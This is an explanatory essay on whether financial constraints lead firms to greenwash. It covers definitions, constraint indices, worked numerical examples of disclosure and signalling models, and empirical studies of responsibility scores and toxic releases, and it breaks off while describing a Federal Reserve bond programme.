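# Financial constraints, profitability and greenwashing

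## What greenwashing is, and what it means for a firm to be short of money

Greenwashing is communication that makes a firm's environmental conduct look better than it is. It includes vague advertising, favorably selected data, unearned product labels and unsupported promises. One proposed explanation is financial. A firm that cannot afford cleaner production may make green claims instead because they cost less, while a firm with money to spare may invest in cleaner production. A similar question arises for AI developers, several of which depend on outside capital and make safety claims that outsiders find hard to check.

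### A gap between claim and conduct

Scholars agree on the general idea of greenwashing but not on the wording. Koch and Denner (2025) quote an older definition, a discrepancy between "green talk" and "green walk", and note that precise definitions vary a good deal. *The Means and End of Greenwash* (Lyon and Montgomery, 2015) has the broadest definition, which covers any communication that misleads people into overly positive beliefs about an organisation's environmental practices or products, whether or not this was intended. For example, an "all natural" claim can be greenwash even if a shopper reads more into it than the manufacturer meant.

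Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, use a narrower definition, poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about it. Lyon and Montgomery object that this requires someone to judge a firm's whole record as "good" or "bad". *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (2024), a working paper with a formal model of investors and polluting firms, avoids this problem by defining greenwashing as positive communication in excess of the firm's abatement effort (what it does to cut its pollution) at the time. Under this definition, a fairly clean firm can also greenwash if its claims exceed its efforts. This definition is the most useful for questions about money because a firm's claims and conduct can each change by degrees, and for different reasons.

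Delmas and Burbano's cruder scheme does make one thing easy to see. A dirty firm that says nothing is not greenwashing, and neither is a clean firm that advertises the fact. A firm becomes a greenwasher either by starting to talk while it is dirty, or by letting its performance slip while it goes on talking. Delmas and Burbano concentrate on the talking, since a firm can change its communications much faster than its performance. (Some firms do the reverse and understate what they have achieved, which researchers call brownwashing.)

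When a power company installs a scrubber, a device that strips pollutants out of exhaust gas before it leaves the chimney, it takes substantive action, meaning a costly change in what the firm does. When another publishes a pledge to halve its emissions by 2040, it takes symbolic action, meaning a statement, policy or gesture that costs little and need not change operations. The second company may still be sincere, and may order its own scrubber next year. Its pledge becomes greenwashing when it leaves people with a better opinion of the company than its conduct warrants, which is hard to establish for a promise about 2040. The Erb Institute's *Greenwashing 3.0* describes commitments about the future as a new model of greenwashing.

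Symbolic and substantive actions are harder to tell apart than the examples of the scrubber and the pledge suggest. *Symbolic or Substantive Action* (2026), a review of environmental management research, found that scholars distinguish them by the firm's intent, the depth of its operational changes, or the environmental results. A utility that fits a scrubber only because a regulator is watching, and then burns more coal, does well on operational changes but badly on intent and results. Operational changes are the criterion most relevant to finance because the firm has to pay for them.

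### Constraint, low profit, distress, slack and growth

A firm can be "short of money" in several ways that need not occur together. The central one is financial constraint, which Lamont, Polk and Saá-Requejo (2001), in *Financial Constraints and Stock Returns*, define as frictions that prevent a firm from funding all the investments it wants to make. They distinguish it from distress and bankruptcy risk, although they expect these to accompany it. Bodnaruk, Loughran and McDonald, in *Using 10-K Text to Gauge Financial Constraints*, describe it as a gap between the cost of a firm's own funds and the cost of outside funds.

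Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2013), in *Do Measures of Financial Constraints Measure Financial Constraints?*, describe financial constraints by the slope of a curve. Let p(k) be the price at which a firm with k units of capital can raise one more. For an unconstrained firm, the curve is nearly flat, so the firm can raise a lot more capital without paying much more for each unit. For a constrained firm, the curve is steep. In the extreme case it is vertical, and nobody will supply the next unit at any price.

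Whited and Wu (2006), in *Financial Constraints Risk*, attach a shadow cost to the shortage. In their model a firm invests so as to maximise what it pays its owners over time, but faces a ceiling on how much new equity it can raise. Write λ for the shadow cost of that ceiling, the extra value of one more dollar inside the firm today. With λ at 0.25, a dollar in the firm's hands is worth $1.25 to its owners. The timing of investment then depends on the ratio

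(1 + λ next year) / (1 + λ this year).

In this model, a shortage of money affects when a firm invests only if the shortage eases or worsens. If money is tight now and will be plentiful next year, so that λ falls from 0.25 to 0, the ratio is 0.8. Each dollar a project returns next year then counts as only 80 cents, which gives the firm a reason to wait. If money is equally tight in both years, the ratio is 1 and the constraint does not affect whether the firm invests now or later.

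Profitability, meaning a firm's earnings in a period, is different from its ability to raise money, as two invented firms show. A family brickworks earns £2 million a year and wants a £6 million filter for its kilns. Its bank already holds the land and kilns as security and will lend no more, and the family knows nobody who would buy shares. The brickworks is profitable but financially constrained. A drug developer loses $80 million a year and has never sold a drug, but it raises money easily because investors like its trial results and buy $300 million of new shares in a week.

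A solar installer that doubles its sales every year and makes a profit, but spends every dollar that comes in on panels and wages, has no slack. Slack means resources beyond what current operations need, either unabsorbed, like free cash, or absorbed, like excess staff. Whether the installer is financially constrained depends on whether its bank would extend its credit line if asked, which is hard to tell from its accounts.

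Financial distress is a serious risk that a firm cannot pay its debts, and it differs from financial constraint. A department store with a bond due in March and no cash is in distress, and it is also constrained because nobody will lend to it. The brickworks is far from distress. Whited and Wu acknowledge that distress and constraint are hard to tell apart in data, and illustrate the difference by comparing a firm on the verge of bankruptcy with a young firm that would grow faster if it could get finance.

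### How researchers measure constraint

Researchers cannot observe what a firm would have paid to raise money it did not raise, so they infer whether the firm is financially constrained from its behavior, its accounts, or what its managers write.

The oldest standard measure of financial constraints is the sensitivity of investment to cash flow. The reasoning is that a firm with easy access to outside money invests whenever it has a good project, while a constrained firm invests when cash comes in. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen introduced the measure in 1988 with 422 firms, and found the sensitivity especially high among the 49 that paid low dividends or none. Kaplan and Zingales then read the annual reports of those 49 firms. According to Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, only 15% of the yearly observations showed evidence that a firm could not fund the investment it wanted, and the sensitivity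 was highest among the firms that looked least constrained. One likely reason is that high cash flow is often also a sign of good prospects, which would make any firm invest more. Kaplan and Zingales later published *Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities are Not Valid Measures of Financing Constraints* (2000). Researchers still use the measure, and it is the main one in *Low-Carbon Transition Capacity*, a 2026 working paper on 13,168 firms.

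Indices built from accounts are more common. Lamont and colleagues took Kaplan and Zingales's hand classification of those same firms, estimated which accounting ratios went with it, and applied the coefficients to firms in general. As Whited and Wu print it, the Kaplan-Zingales index (rounded here) is

−1.002 × cash flow + 3.139 × long-term debt − 39.368 × dividends − 1.315 × cash + 0.283 × q,

where everything but q is a share of total assets, and q is the market value of the firm's assets relative to their book value. A higher score means more constrained. Debt dominates it. Whited and Wu's own index comes from estimating λ in their model:

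−0.091 × cash flow − 0.062 (if the firm pays a dividend) + 0.021 × long-term debt − 0.044 × log of total assets + 0.102 × industry sales growth − 0.035 × own sales growth.

The industry term is included because a firm that grows slowly in a fast-growing industry may lack finance. The size-age index comes from *New Evidence on Measuring Financial Constraints* (Hadlock and Pierce, 2010). Hadlock and Pierce read company filings for a random sample of firms and found that size and age were particularly useful predictors of financial constraints. The index classes small, young firms as constrained.

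These formulas can give opposite answers about the same firm. Here are two more invented companies, neither of which pays a dividend.

| | Battery start-up | Steelmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Age | 4 years | 60 years |
| Cash flow / assets | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Long-term debt / assets | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cash / assets | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| q | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Sales growth, own (industry) | 30% (15%) | 2% (0%) |
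| Kaplan-Zingales score | 0.29 | 1.83 |

In Whited and Wu's sample, the least constrained quarter of firms on the Kaplan-Zingales index averaged 0.25 and the most constrained quarter 1.81, so the start-up looks unconstrained and the steelmaker highly constrained. The Whited-Wu index ranks them the other way round. The start-up scores about 0.21 higher, meaning more constrained, which is roughly the gap between the average scores of the least and most constrained quarters in that sample. Nearly all of the difference comes from size. The size-age index also rates the start-up as constrained.

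The pattern is similar in real data. Whited and Wu found a correlation of −0.019 between their index and the Kaplan-Zingales index, which is effectively zero. Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist found that 97.5% of the firms classed as constrained by the size-age index are also classed as constrained by the Whited-Wu index, but only 44.5% are by Kaplan-Zingales. The agreement between size-age and Whited-Wu is weak evidence that either measures constraints well, because both rely on firm size.

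Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist used changes in American state taxes to test whether any of these indices find firms that really cannot raise money. Interest payments are tax-deductible, so when a state raises its corporate tax, debt becomes more attractive to profitable firms there, and they should borrow more unless they are constrained. The study compared them with firms across the border in neighbouring states, which shared the local economy but not the tax rise. The average listed firm raised its long-term debt by 1.3 percentage points of assets. Private firms, which plausibly do face constraints, raised theirs by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points. Listed firms that counted as "constrained" on the three indices, or because they paid no dividend or had no credit rating, had no visible trouble borrowing and raised theirs by 1.2 to 2.1 points.

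On this evidence, the measures mostly pick out firms in a growth phase. Firms without a credit rating grew their sales by 27.7% a year, against 11.7% for rated firms, and spent 7.7% of assets on research and development, against 2.3%. The exception is the Kaplan-Zingales index, which selects firms with a lot of debt. The tax test leaves out firms in years when they made a loss, but two further tests that include such firms supported the same conclusion. Companies with junk-rated bonds did behave as though constrained. A 2015 version of *Do Measures of Financial Constraints Measure Financial Constraints?* found the same for firms that a standard model places close to default, so distress and constraint overlap in practice even if they differ in theory. A study that uses only the size-age index and reports that "constrained" firms greenwash more may therefore have found only that young or small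 firms do.

Other measures use the text of company reports. Accounts contain no direct information about the projects a firm would like to do or the financing it would need, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Are Financial Constraints Priced?* (2018) points out, but the 10-K, the annual report that American listed companies file, sometimes does. Hoberg and Maksimovic (2015), in *Redefining Financial Constraints*, score the text of 10-Ks, with separate measures for trouble raising equity and trouble borrowing. Bodnaruk, Loughran and McDonald count words that suggest constraint. According to a summary by the CFA Institute (2015), firms with trouble raising equity tend to have high growth and little profit, while firms with trouble borrowing have lower growth and more debt. These two groups roughly match the battery start-up and the steelmaker, which suggests that the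 accounting indices disagree partly because they measure different kinds of trouble.

*Defining Current and Expected Financial Constraints Using AI*, by Cho, McGowan and Schröder, uses a language model to separate firms that report constraints now from firms that expect them later. Firms that expect constraints build up cash, while those already constrained have little cash and more debt. A large cash balance can therefore be spare money or a precaution against a shortage.

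Text measures of financial constraints have their own weakness in studies of greenwashing because managers write the text. A firm that slants what it tells the public about its emissions might also slant what it tells investors about its finances. Securities law discourages this, but the risk seems real enough that a result deserves more trust if it holds with both a text measure and an accounting measure than if it holds with only one.

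### Which way the causation runs

If a study measured everything perfectly and found that firms with easy access to money pollute less, it still might not show which causes which. Money may pay for scrubbers, or lenders may prefer clean firms. *Low-Carbon Transition Capacity* argues for the second explanation. It reports that firms with revenue from environmentally beneficial products depend less on their own cash flow for investment, and suggests that this is because such revenue reassures investors. It acknowledges that firms with easy finance may instead have been the ones able to go green in the first place. It also raises the possibility of an omitted variable. A capable management team might both persuade a bank to lend and run a cleaner plant, in which case neither money nor conduct would be causing the other.

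Controlling for size, industry and governance helps only with factors that a researcher can measure. A quasi-natural experiment also helps with unmeasured factors, by using an outside event that changes some firms' finances for reasons unrelated to their environmental conduct. Xu and Kim, finance researchers who study toxic emissions, use three such events. A 2004 American law cut the tax on repatriated foreign earnings from 35% to 5.25%, which gave some firms a windfall. Changes in real estate prices raised the value of the collateral that some firms could offer lenders. Surges of money into mutual funds temporarily raised some firms' share prices, which made it easier for them to issue new shares. If firms that received such a boost then clean up more than similar firms that did not, better management is a poor explanation, because the tax cut, for example, did not change how firms were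 managed.

Each of these designs assumes that the event affected firms' conduct only through money. That is easy to believe of the tax holiday but harder to believe of real estate, because property prices rise when the local economy is booming, and a boom can affect a factory's emissions in several ways. The result also applies only to the firms that the event affected. Companies with profits held abroad in 2004 were multinationals, so they would not have included the brickworks.

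### Two claims to test

The financial explanation of greenwashing contains two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The action claim is that a shortage of money reduces substantive environmental action. Xu and Kim argue that abatement requires energy, labour, contractors and raw materials, while dumping untreated waste is often the cheapest option, so a firm that has to save money will spend less on abatement.

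One claim is that a shortage of money increases misleading communication. *Legal Constraint*, from SKEMA Publika, the think tank of a French business school, argues that firms with a poor environmental record face pressure on their reputation, and that greenwashing lets them keep a good image without the financial and operational cost of real improvement. A firm that cannot meet that cost should be the most tempted to greenwash.

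If the brickworks gave up on its filter and kept quiet about it, its behaviour would support the action claim but not the talk claim. If it also left last year's brochure on its website, the gap between claim and conduct would widen although nobody at the firm had written anything new. Many studies score greenwashing as environmental disclosure minus environmental performance, and this score rises by the same amount whether the firm has started to boast or has only stopped cleaning up.

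## Why a shortage of money might replace action with talk

The argument that firms short of money swap environmental action for talk has five premises:

- Environmental action costs money now and pays off later.
- Financial constraint makes money now worth more than money later.
- Claims are cheap.
- Claims bring in capital or customers, or make officials more lenient.
- If a claim is false, exposure is uncertain and comes late.

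If all five premises hold, a constrained firm has a reason to postpone buying the scrubber and publish the pledge instead. Each premise has exceptions, and those about talk are less certain than those about action.

### Why action is easy to postpone

Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, treat pollution abatement as a trade-off between its cost and the legal liabilities it might avoid. The cost is certain and comes first, while much of the return comes from avoiding fines or lawsuits, perhaps years later. The American plants in their study released an average of 65.1% of their toxic waste directly into the environment, although the Environmental Protection Agency ranks release among the least desirable options.

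Some green investments pay for themselves quickly. An efficient motor lowers the electricity bill from the first month, so a firm that is short of cash has good reason to want one. In *Implications of investor-focused ESG reporting ... and misreporting*, Friedman, Heinle and Luneva model environmental effort as something that can either raise or lower a firm's cash flow. The premise that green investment drains cash is therefore wrong for much energy saving. It is more plausible for filters, water treatment and safe disposal, which rarely produce anything a firm can sell.

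Pollution control also has running costs. *Pollution Abatement Investment under Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty* (2023), a working paper, cites a survey that found American manufacturers spent $5.9 billion on pollution-control investment in 2005 and $20.7 billion on operating costs. A firm that needs cash can save money immediately by running its existing pollution-control equipment less, so it may not have to cancel a project.

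A harder objection is that abatement works like insurance. A fine does the most damage to a firm with no cash, so a constrained firm might want protection against fines more than a rich firm does. The same working paper has a simple model that includes this effect. A firm with output of 1 owes b, spends a on abatement, and then pays a pollution tax whose rate it does not know in advance. Its emissions are ē/(ε + a), where ē and ε are constants, so more abatement means lower emissions. The firm runs out of cash if the tax rate turns out higher than

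(1 − b − a)(ε + a) / ē.

Abatement shrinks the first bracket because it uses up cash, and enlarges the second because it cuts the tax bill. An extra dollar of abatement therefore protects the firm only while a is below (1 − b − ε)/2. If ε is 0.1, extra abatement protects a firm that owes 30% of its output until it spends 30% of output on abatement, but protects a firm that owes 80% only until it spends 5%.

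Heavy debt thus weakens the insurance motive without removing it. The paper concludes that constrained firms tend to abate less, though a firm with moderate debt and a serious fear of fines could abate more. Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman (2012), in *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness*, reach the same conclusion from a simple limit on cash, whatever the firm's motive for doing good.

### Why talk might pay

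*Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026), a working paper, distinguishes cheating, such as falsifying an emissions figure, from deceptive language, which is vague, evasive or overly optimistic but need not contain a false statement. An auditor can check a figure, but deceptive language is hard to detect or regulate, and it costs little more than the time it takes to write.

The low cost of environmental claims explains why a financially constrained firm can make them, but not why it would make more of them than a rich firm, which can publish a brochure just as easily. To explain that difference, the claims have to bring in something that the constrained firm values more, and the obvious candidate is money.

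Some evidence suggests that environmental claims bring in money. *Strategic Environmental Deception* measures deceptive wording around environmental terms in 228,912 transcripts of American firms' conference calls from 2002 to 2019. Firms that used more of it had temporarily higher stock returns, larger inflows from green funds and better environmental ratings than firms with similar environmental performance. These are associations, and some fade as better information arrives. But a temporary rise in the share price may be enough for a firm that has to sell shares this year.

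In Friedman and colleagues' model, investors anticipate exaggeration and allow for it in the price, but managers still exaggerate because the price rises with reported performance. A manager who reported honestly would suffer the same discount as everyone else, so an exaggerated claim can be worthwhile even if it only avoids a loss. However, the price response that rewards exaggeration also rewards real effort. When more investors care about the environment, both greenwashing incentives and expected environmental performance rise in the model, which does not fit the argument that talk replaces action.

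*InvestESG* (2024), a simulation of companies and investors, raises a similar doubt. A company programmed to greenwash earned a higher score for environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance and attracted climate-conscious investors. But when the simulated companies could learn from experience, they tried greenwashing, soon abandoned it and invested in real emissions cuts instead, regardless of how much greenwashing cost. Greenwashing can therefore benefit a company without benefiting it more than real cuts would. The best reply in defence of the replacement argument is that a firm without the money for real cuts cannot choose them.

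The argument that greenwashing earns firms leniency from regulators is weaker. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) cites research on firms that use voluntary environmental programmes to head off public regulation. *DeepGreen* (2025), which studies Chinese firms, argues that greenwashing makes regulators suspect hidden violations, and predicts more penalties for firms that do it. Both could be right, since a legislator deciding whether to write a new rule knows less about a particular factory than the inspector who visits it.

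*Strategic Environmental Deception* challenges the idea that constrained firms gain the most from talk, arguing that financially strong firms may benefit more from a green image and manage the reputational risk better. A constrained firm may value each dollar more but still receive fewer dollars for the same claim. The paper also finds that the link between pollution and deceptive wording is stronger among unconstrained firms.

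Greenwashing does get exposed. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* mentions a European Commission investigation of twenty airlines and a civil action by the Australian securities regulator against the fund manager Vanguard. But exposure takes time. In *Strategic Environmental Deception*, firms used more deceptive language in calls held during the year of the pollution and the first half of the next, when outsiders still knew little about it. This suggests that managers take the delay into account.

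The loss from exposure may also be smaller than the publicity suggests. *The Price of Greenwashing* (2026) cites a 2005 study by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, which found that the market losses of firms that broke environmental rules came almost entirely from legal penalties rather than damage to reputation. If the same is true of misleading claims, a firm that misleads people without breaking a law would lose little market value when exposed, though a lender that notices might still charge it more. A penalty could badly hurt a firm that is still short of money when it arrives.

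### An example in numbers

Suppose a paper mill can build a water treatment plant for $10 million that will later save it $11 million in fines and discharge fees. If the mill can raise money easily, it builds the plant and comes out $1 million ahead, ignoring ordinary interest.

Now suppose money is tight today but will be plentiful when the savings arrive. With a shadow cost of 20%, each dollar the mill spends today counts as $1.20. The plant costs the equivalent of $12 million and saves $11 million, so the mill drops it.

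The mill could also claim that its waste water is clean. The claim costs $0.2 million and brings in $1 million now. If the claim is false and somebody exposes it, the mill pays a $5 million penalty later. An unconstrained mill gains $0.8 million from a false claim, so the risk is worth taking if the chance of exposure is below 0.8/5, or 16%. For the constrained mill, the same $0.8 million counts as $0.96 million, and the threshold rises to 19.2%.

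| When the penalty falls | What a $5m penalty counts as | Constrained mill lies if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| After the shortage has ended | $5m | 19.2% |
| While money is equally scarce | $6m | 16% |
| After the shadow cost has risen to 50% | $7.5m | 12.8% |

If the shortage persists, the constrained mill is no more willing to lie than the unconstrained one, and if the shortage gets worse, the constrained mill is less willing. But financial distress can make a mill more willing to lie, because its owners may never have to pay the penalty. If there is a 30% chance that the mill will go bankrupt before anyone can collect the penalty, the threshold in the top row rises from 19.2% to about 27%.

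As in Whited and Wu's model, a shortage that persists would not stop a mill from building the plant, because it would then value the $11 million of savings at $13.2 million. But a mill whose bank refuses to lend cannot build the plant, though it can probably still find $0.2 million for a claim.

A shortage of money can more easily lead the mill to cancel the plant than to make a false claim it would not otherwise have made. The mill cancels the plant if its shadow cost is above 10% and the shortage will ease, or if it cannot raise $10 million. For the shortage to cause the false claim, people have to believe the claim, the reward has to arrive while money is scarce, and the penalty has to come afterwards. The chance of exposure also has to be between 16% and 19.2%. Below 16% the mill would lie even with plenty of money, and above 19.2% it would not lie at all. Doubling the shadow cost to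 40% raises the upper limit only to 22.4%.

A shortage of money can also widen the gap between what a firm says and what it does even if the firm says nothing new, as with the brickworks and its old brochure. If the mill had already promised clean waste water on its website, cancelling the plant would be enough to widen the gap. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) treats communication and performance as separate dimensions, which makes it possible to distinguish such a mill from one that has started to boast.

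### Disclosure under threat of audit

The example fixes the chance of exposure, but in practice it depends on who is checking, and firms can respond to closer checks by saying less. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) offer what they believe is the first economic model of this problem. Their greenwasher never lies, but reports good news and leaves out bad news. They give the example of the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which promoted its advanced wastewater treatment although only 3 of its 26 ships had it. Those 3 sailed to Alaska, where the law was strict.

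In the model, a firm has two activities that affect the environment. Each succeeds with probability r and is then worth u to the firm's market value. Otherwise it fails and is worth a smaller amount, d. The manager has probability θ of learning each outcome before the public does. He can then report or withhold it, but outsiders can verify anything he reports, so he cannot invent a success. He wants the highest possible share price.

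If the firm reports one success and says nothing about its other activity, an environmental campaigner investigates. With probability α, the campaigner discovers what the manager knew about that activity. If the manager was hiding a failure, the campaigner imposes a penalty P, perhaps by organising a boycott. The penalty is for reporting a success while hiding a failure, not for the failure itself, so a firm that reports nothing avoids it.

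A manager who knows that he has one success and one failure can report both, report only the success (which is greenwashing), or report nothing. His best choice depends on what investors already expect. If the firm has a poor reputation, investors expect failures anyway, so he reports both, because admitting the failure does little harm and reporting the success helps a lot. If the firm has a very good reputation, reporting the success helps little and admitting the failure does a lot of harm, so he reports nothing. Greenwashing appeals most to firms whose reputations fall in between.

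The following table applies Lyon and Maxwell's formulas to invented numbers. A success is worth $10 million, a failure is worth nothing, and the manager has a 50% chance of learning each outcome early. The average firm has a 60% chance of success in each activity, and the admired firm has an 80% chance. The campaigner's penalty is $20 million, and the chance of receiving it rises from 15% to 50%, so the expected penalty rises from $3 million to $10 million. Each entry is the firm's value in millions of dollars after subtracting the expected penalty, given that investors anticipate its strategy. The best choice is in bold.

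| | Report both | Report only the success | Report nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average firm, expected penalty $3m | 10.0 | **11.3** | 8.6 |
| Admired firm, expected penalty $3m | 10.0 | **13.7** | 13.3 |
| Average firm, expected penalty $10m | **10.0** | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| Admired firm, expected penalty $10m | 10.0 | 8.0 | **12.7** |

Both firms greenwash when the expected penalty is low. When it is high, both stop, the average firm by admitting its failure and the admired firm by no longer mentioning its success. Punishing greenwash always reduces it in this model, but can also leave the public knowing less.

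Staying silent helps a firm only if investors think the manager might not know its environmental impact. If the firm has an environmental management system, which includes procedures for measuring that impact, investors suspect that a silent manager is hiding something and mark the firm down. When the expected penalty is high, firms whose chance of success is above 1/(2 − θ) stay silent and the rest report everything. This threshold is 67% when θ is 0.5 and 95% when θ is 0.95, so at the higher value nearly every firm reports everything. Unfortunately, firms in the model have no reason to install such a system, because they benefit from being able to plead ignorance.

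Lyon and Maxwell cite better evidence for firms disclosing more than for firms staying silent. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters. This fits the prediction that dirty firms disclose more under scrutiny, although a page count does not show how candid they were. The evidence for silence comes mainly from interviews in which managers worried that promoting their good deeds would look self-serving.

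No firm in the model is short of money, but a shortage would matter when a firm is about to sell shares, because it then cares more about today's share price than about a later penalty. If it gives today's price 20% more weight, an expected penalty of $3 million affects its choice as much as one of $2.5 million would otherwise. With the numbers in the table, this extra weight widens the range of firms certain to greenwash from those with a 46% to 82% chance of success to those with a 40% to 86% chance. As with the paper mill, the effect disappears if the penalty arrives while money is still scarce.

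Lyon and Maxwell also take the firm's projects as given, so their model cannot show talk replacing action. They suggest this could happen if a firm that wants something to report moves scarce funds from valuable but risky environmental projects to safe ones that achieve little. The firm would still be spending money on the environment, but on projects chosen for publicity.

### When a claim is a credible signal

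In this model, greenwashers imitate honest firms. Some firms honestly report a single success because they do not yet know how their other activity turned out. A firm hiding a failure makes the same report, and investors cannot tell the two apart, which hurts the honest firms. At the lower penalty, an honest report from the admired type of firm would be worth $18 million if no firm imitated it, but because some do, investors pay only $16.7 million.

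A claim is a credible signal when the reward for making it is larger than the cost to a clean firm but smaller than the cost to a dirty one, including any expected penalty. A sentence on a website costs both firms the same to write, so it is credible only if false claims carry a real risk of punishment. Regular measurements of a mill's waste water by an outside laboratory are much harder to copy, because a mill without a treatment plant would have to build one first, while a mill that already has one pays only the laboratory.

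Revenue from environmentally beneficial products can also be a signal. *Low-Carbon Transition Capacity* predicts that it reassures investors most in high-pollution industries, where they have more reason to doubt that a firm can adapt. This signal is hard to fake because customers have to buy the products, although a firm can still define green products too broadly.

A shortage of money makes a dirty firm more tempted to imitate a clean one if the reward comes now and the cost comes later. If the firm has to pay the whole cost immediately, the shortage makes the cost and the reward matter more by the same proportion, so the decision does not change. A shortage can also keep clean firms from signalling that they are clean. A small, clean firm that cannot afford certification looks the same as a dirty firm that would fail it, so investors who rely on expensive signals partly select firms for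 their wealth.

Credible signals can also make action worthwhile again. For the constrained paper mill, the treatment plant would lose $1 million. Building it would make the mill's claim about clean water true, but a true claim was worth only $0.96 million. If the claim brought in $1.1 million instead of $1 million, it would be worth $1.08 million to the mill, more than the loss on the plant. The mill would then build the plant unless the chance of exposure were below 20%, in which case it would still prefer to lie because the expected penalty would be less than the $1 million loss.

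## Does a shortage of money reduce costly environmental action?

Most studies that measure firms' conduct find that firms pollute less when they can raise money more easily. Estimates of the fall in toxic releases from American factories range from 8% to about 21%. The studies differ in what they count as conduct and in what made money easier to raise, and both differences affect how well they support the claim that a shortage of money reduces costly environmental action.

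### Responsibility scores and the internet bubble

Hong and colleagues model a firm that divides a fixed amount of cash between capital, which produces its output, and "goodness", their term for spending on social and environmental responsibility. The first dollars of capital are extremely productive, while the first dollar of goodness has only limited value, so a firm with very little cash spends all of it on capital, and a firm with more cash spends on both. Once the firm has enough cash to fund all the capital and goodness it wants, extra cash doesn't change its spending on either.

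As an invented example, suppose K million dollars of capital produces output worth 4√K million, and the firm values G million dollars of goodness at 2 ln(1 + G) million. The firm would make the same choices whether this value was extra profit or only the manager's satisfaction.

| Cash available | Spent on capital | Spent on goodness |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| $3 million | $2.44 million | $0.56 million |
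| $5 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| $10 million | $4 million | $1 million |

If money becomes easier to raise, constrained firms should therefore spend more on goodness, while unconstrained firms should spend the same as before. The poorest firms may not spend more either, because a firm with only $0.5 million would spend another $0.5 million on capital.

Hong and colleagues test the model on companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from 1991 to 2008. They measure goodness with ratings from KLD, a company that assessed firms on community activities, diversity, employee relations, the environment, products and governance. A firm gains a point for each strength and loses one for each concern. The average score was 0.41, with a standard deviation of 2.42.

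Financially constrained firms had lower scores by all three of the study's measures of constraint. Firms that had bought back no shares in the previous year scored 0.23 lower than the others. One-standard-deviation improvements in the Kaplan-Zingales index and in bond ratings were associated with scores 0.16 and 0.45 higher, respectively. These differences are modest and could have other causes, such as better management.

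The internet bubble of 1996 to 2000 allowed a better test, because share prices rose so far that even constrained firms outside the technology industry could sell new shares on good terms. Hong and colleagues left out technology firms, sorted the others by how constrained they had been in 1991 and 1992, and followed their scores. During the bubble, constrained firms' scores rose relative to other firms' scores, by roughly enough to cancel their usual disadvantage.

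The gain disappeared after the bubble. If constrained firms had been catching up for some unrelated reason, the gap should have kept closing after 2000. Hong and colleagues estimated the relative rise and fall separately and found that they were about the same size.

When the study classed firms by share buybacks, the constrained group was not behind in normal years and moved somewhat ahead during the bubble, whereas the model predicts only that constrained firms catch up. A boom also changes more than share prices. For example, firms competing for scarce workers have a reason to treat them better, although this would explain the result only if it affected constrained firms more.

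Another test uses the share prices of individual firms. A company with ample cash does not need to sell shares, so its share price should not affect its spending on social responsibility. For a financially constrained company, a high share price makes it cheaper to raise money. Hong and colleagues found that responsibility scores rose with the ratio of a firm's market value to its book value, and that constrained firms, as identified by the Kaplan-Zingales index, accounted for the whole relationship. The result was similar when they used bond ratings to identify constrained firms, but not statistically significant when they used share buybacks. This test is less convincing than the one based on the bubble, because investors who care about responsibility may pay more for the shares of responsible firms.

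Hong and colleagues also conclude that goodness depends on spare money much more than ordinary investment does. During the bubble, firms without buybacks raised their research and development spending by $48.8 million relative to other firms, or 14% of the average. Their capital spending rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. But research spending rose by about 8% of a standard deviation and the goodness score by roughly 10%, so at least on this measure, goodness was not much more sensitive to spare money than research spending was.

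### What the scores record

KLD's environmental ratings mix policies with outcomes. The five possible strengths include a strong pollution prevention programme and leadership in energy efficiency, which are poor measures of how much a firm emits. The six possible concerns are closer to outcomes and include hazardous waste sites, violations of environmental regulations and emissions of toxic chemicals, though a firm can lose a point just for making agricultural chemicals.

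Each item is worth one point or nothing, so a firm could halve its toxic emissions and still lose the point for them, or gain a point with a prevention programme that achieves little. The environment is only one of the six categories. When Hong and colleagues repeated the bubble test on each category, the environmental score moved in the expected direction, but the estimates were less precise.

The study is therefore good evidence that money affects what raters notice about a firm, but weaker evidence that money affects the firm's pollution. Firms with easier access to money can also spend it on symbolic action, which may explain some of the rise in scores.

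### Toxic releases from American factories

Xu and Kim measure pollution directly, using the Toxics Release Inventory for 1990 to 2014, a public register in which American plants above a certain size must report how much of each listed chemical they release each year. Researchers can use it to compare the same plant before and after its parent company's finances change.

Xu and Kim first show that plants release more pollution when their parent company is more financially constrained, using both Hoberg and Maksimovic's text measure and that of Bodnaruk, Loughran and McDonald. Their stronger evidence comes from the three outside events described earlier: the 2004 tax cut on repatriated earnings, rises in real estate values, and surges of money into mutual funds.

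After each event, the affected firms reduced their toxic releases. The reductions ranged from 8% to 18%, with an average of about 14%.

The agreement between the three tests matters more than any single result. A local boom might explain why factories' releases fell when property prices rose, but not why releases also fell after a tax cut on foreign profits, or after mutual funds bought a firm's shares because investors had sent the funds money. The three events also affected different kinds of firm.

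Xu and Kim also report that constrained firms spend 14% less on abatement, or $7.14 million a year for the average firm in their data. This links the constrained firms' extra pollution to a cut in costly environmental action.

Their estimate of the harm to society is less reliable. They use an Environmental Protection Agency report on the Clean Air Act to estimate that each dollar of abatement brings $60 of public benefit. Multiplying this by the $7.14 million gives $428 million a year for an average firm. They put the loss from all firms over the whole period at about $8 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the figure for one firm, since $428 million a year adds up to more than $8 billion in 19 years.

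### Cheaper debt and cleaner plants

Two other studies of American factories used changes in the cost or availability of debt. Goetz (2018), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, studied a Federal Reserve programme, announced in September 2011, to buy $400 billion of long-term government bonds and sell the same value of short-term ones. The Federal Reserve later added another $267 billion. This left fewer long-term government bonds for investors to buy, so companies could sell their own long-term bonds on better terms.

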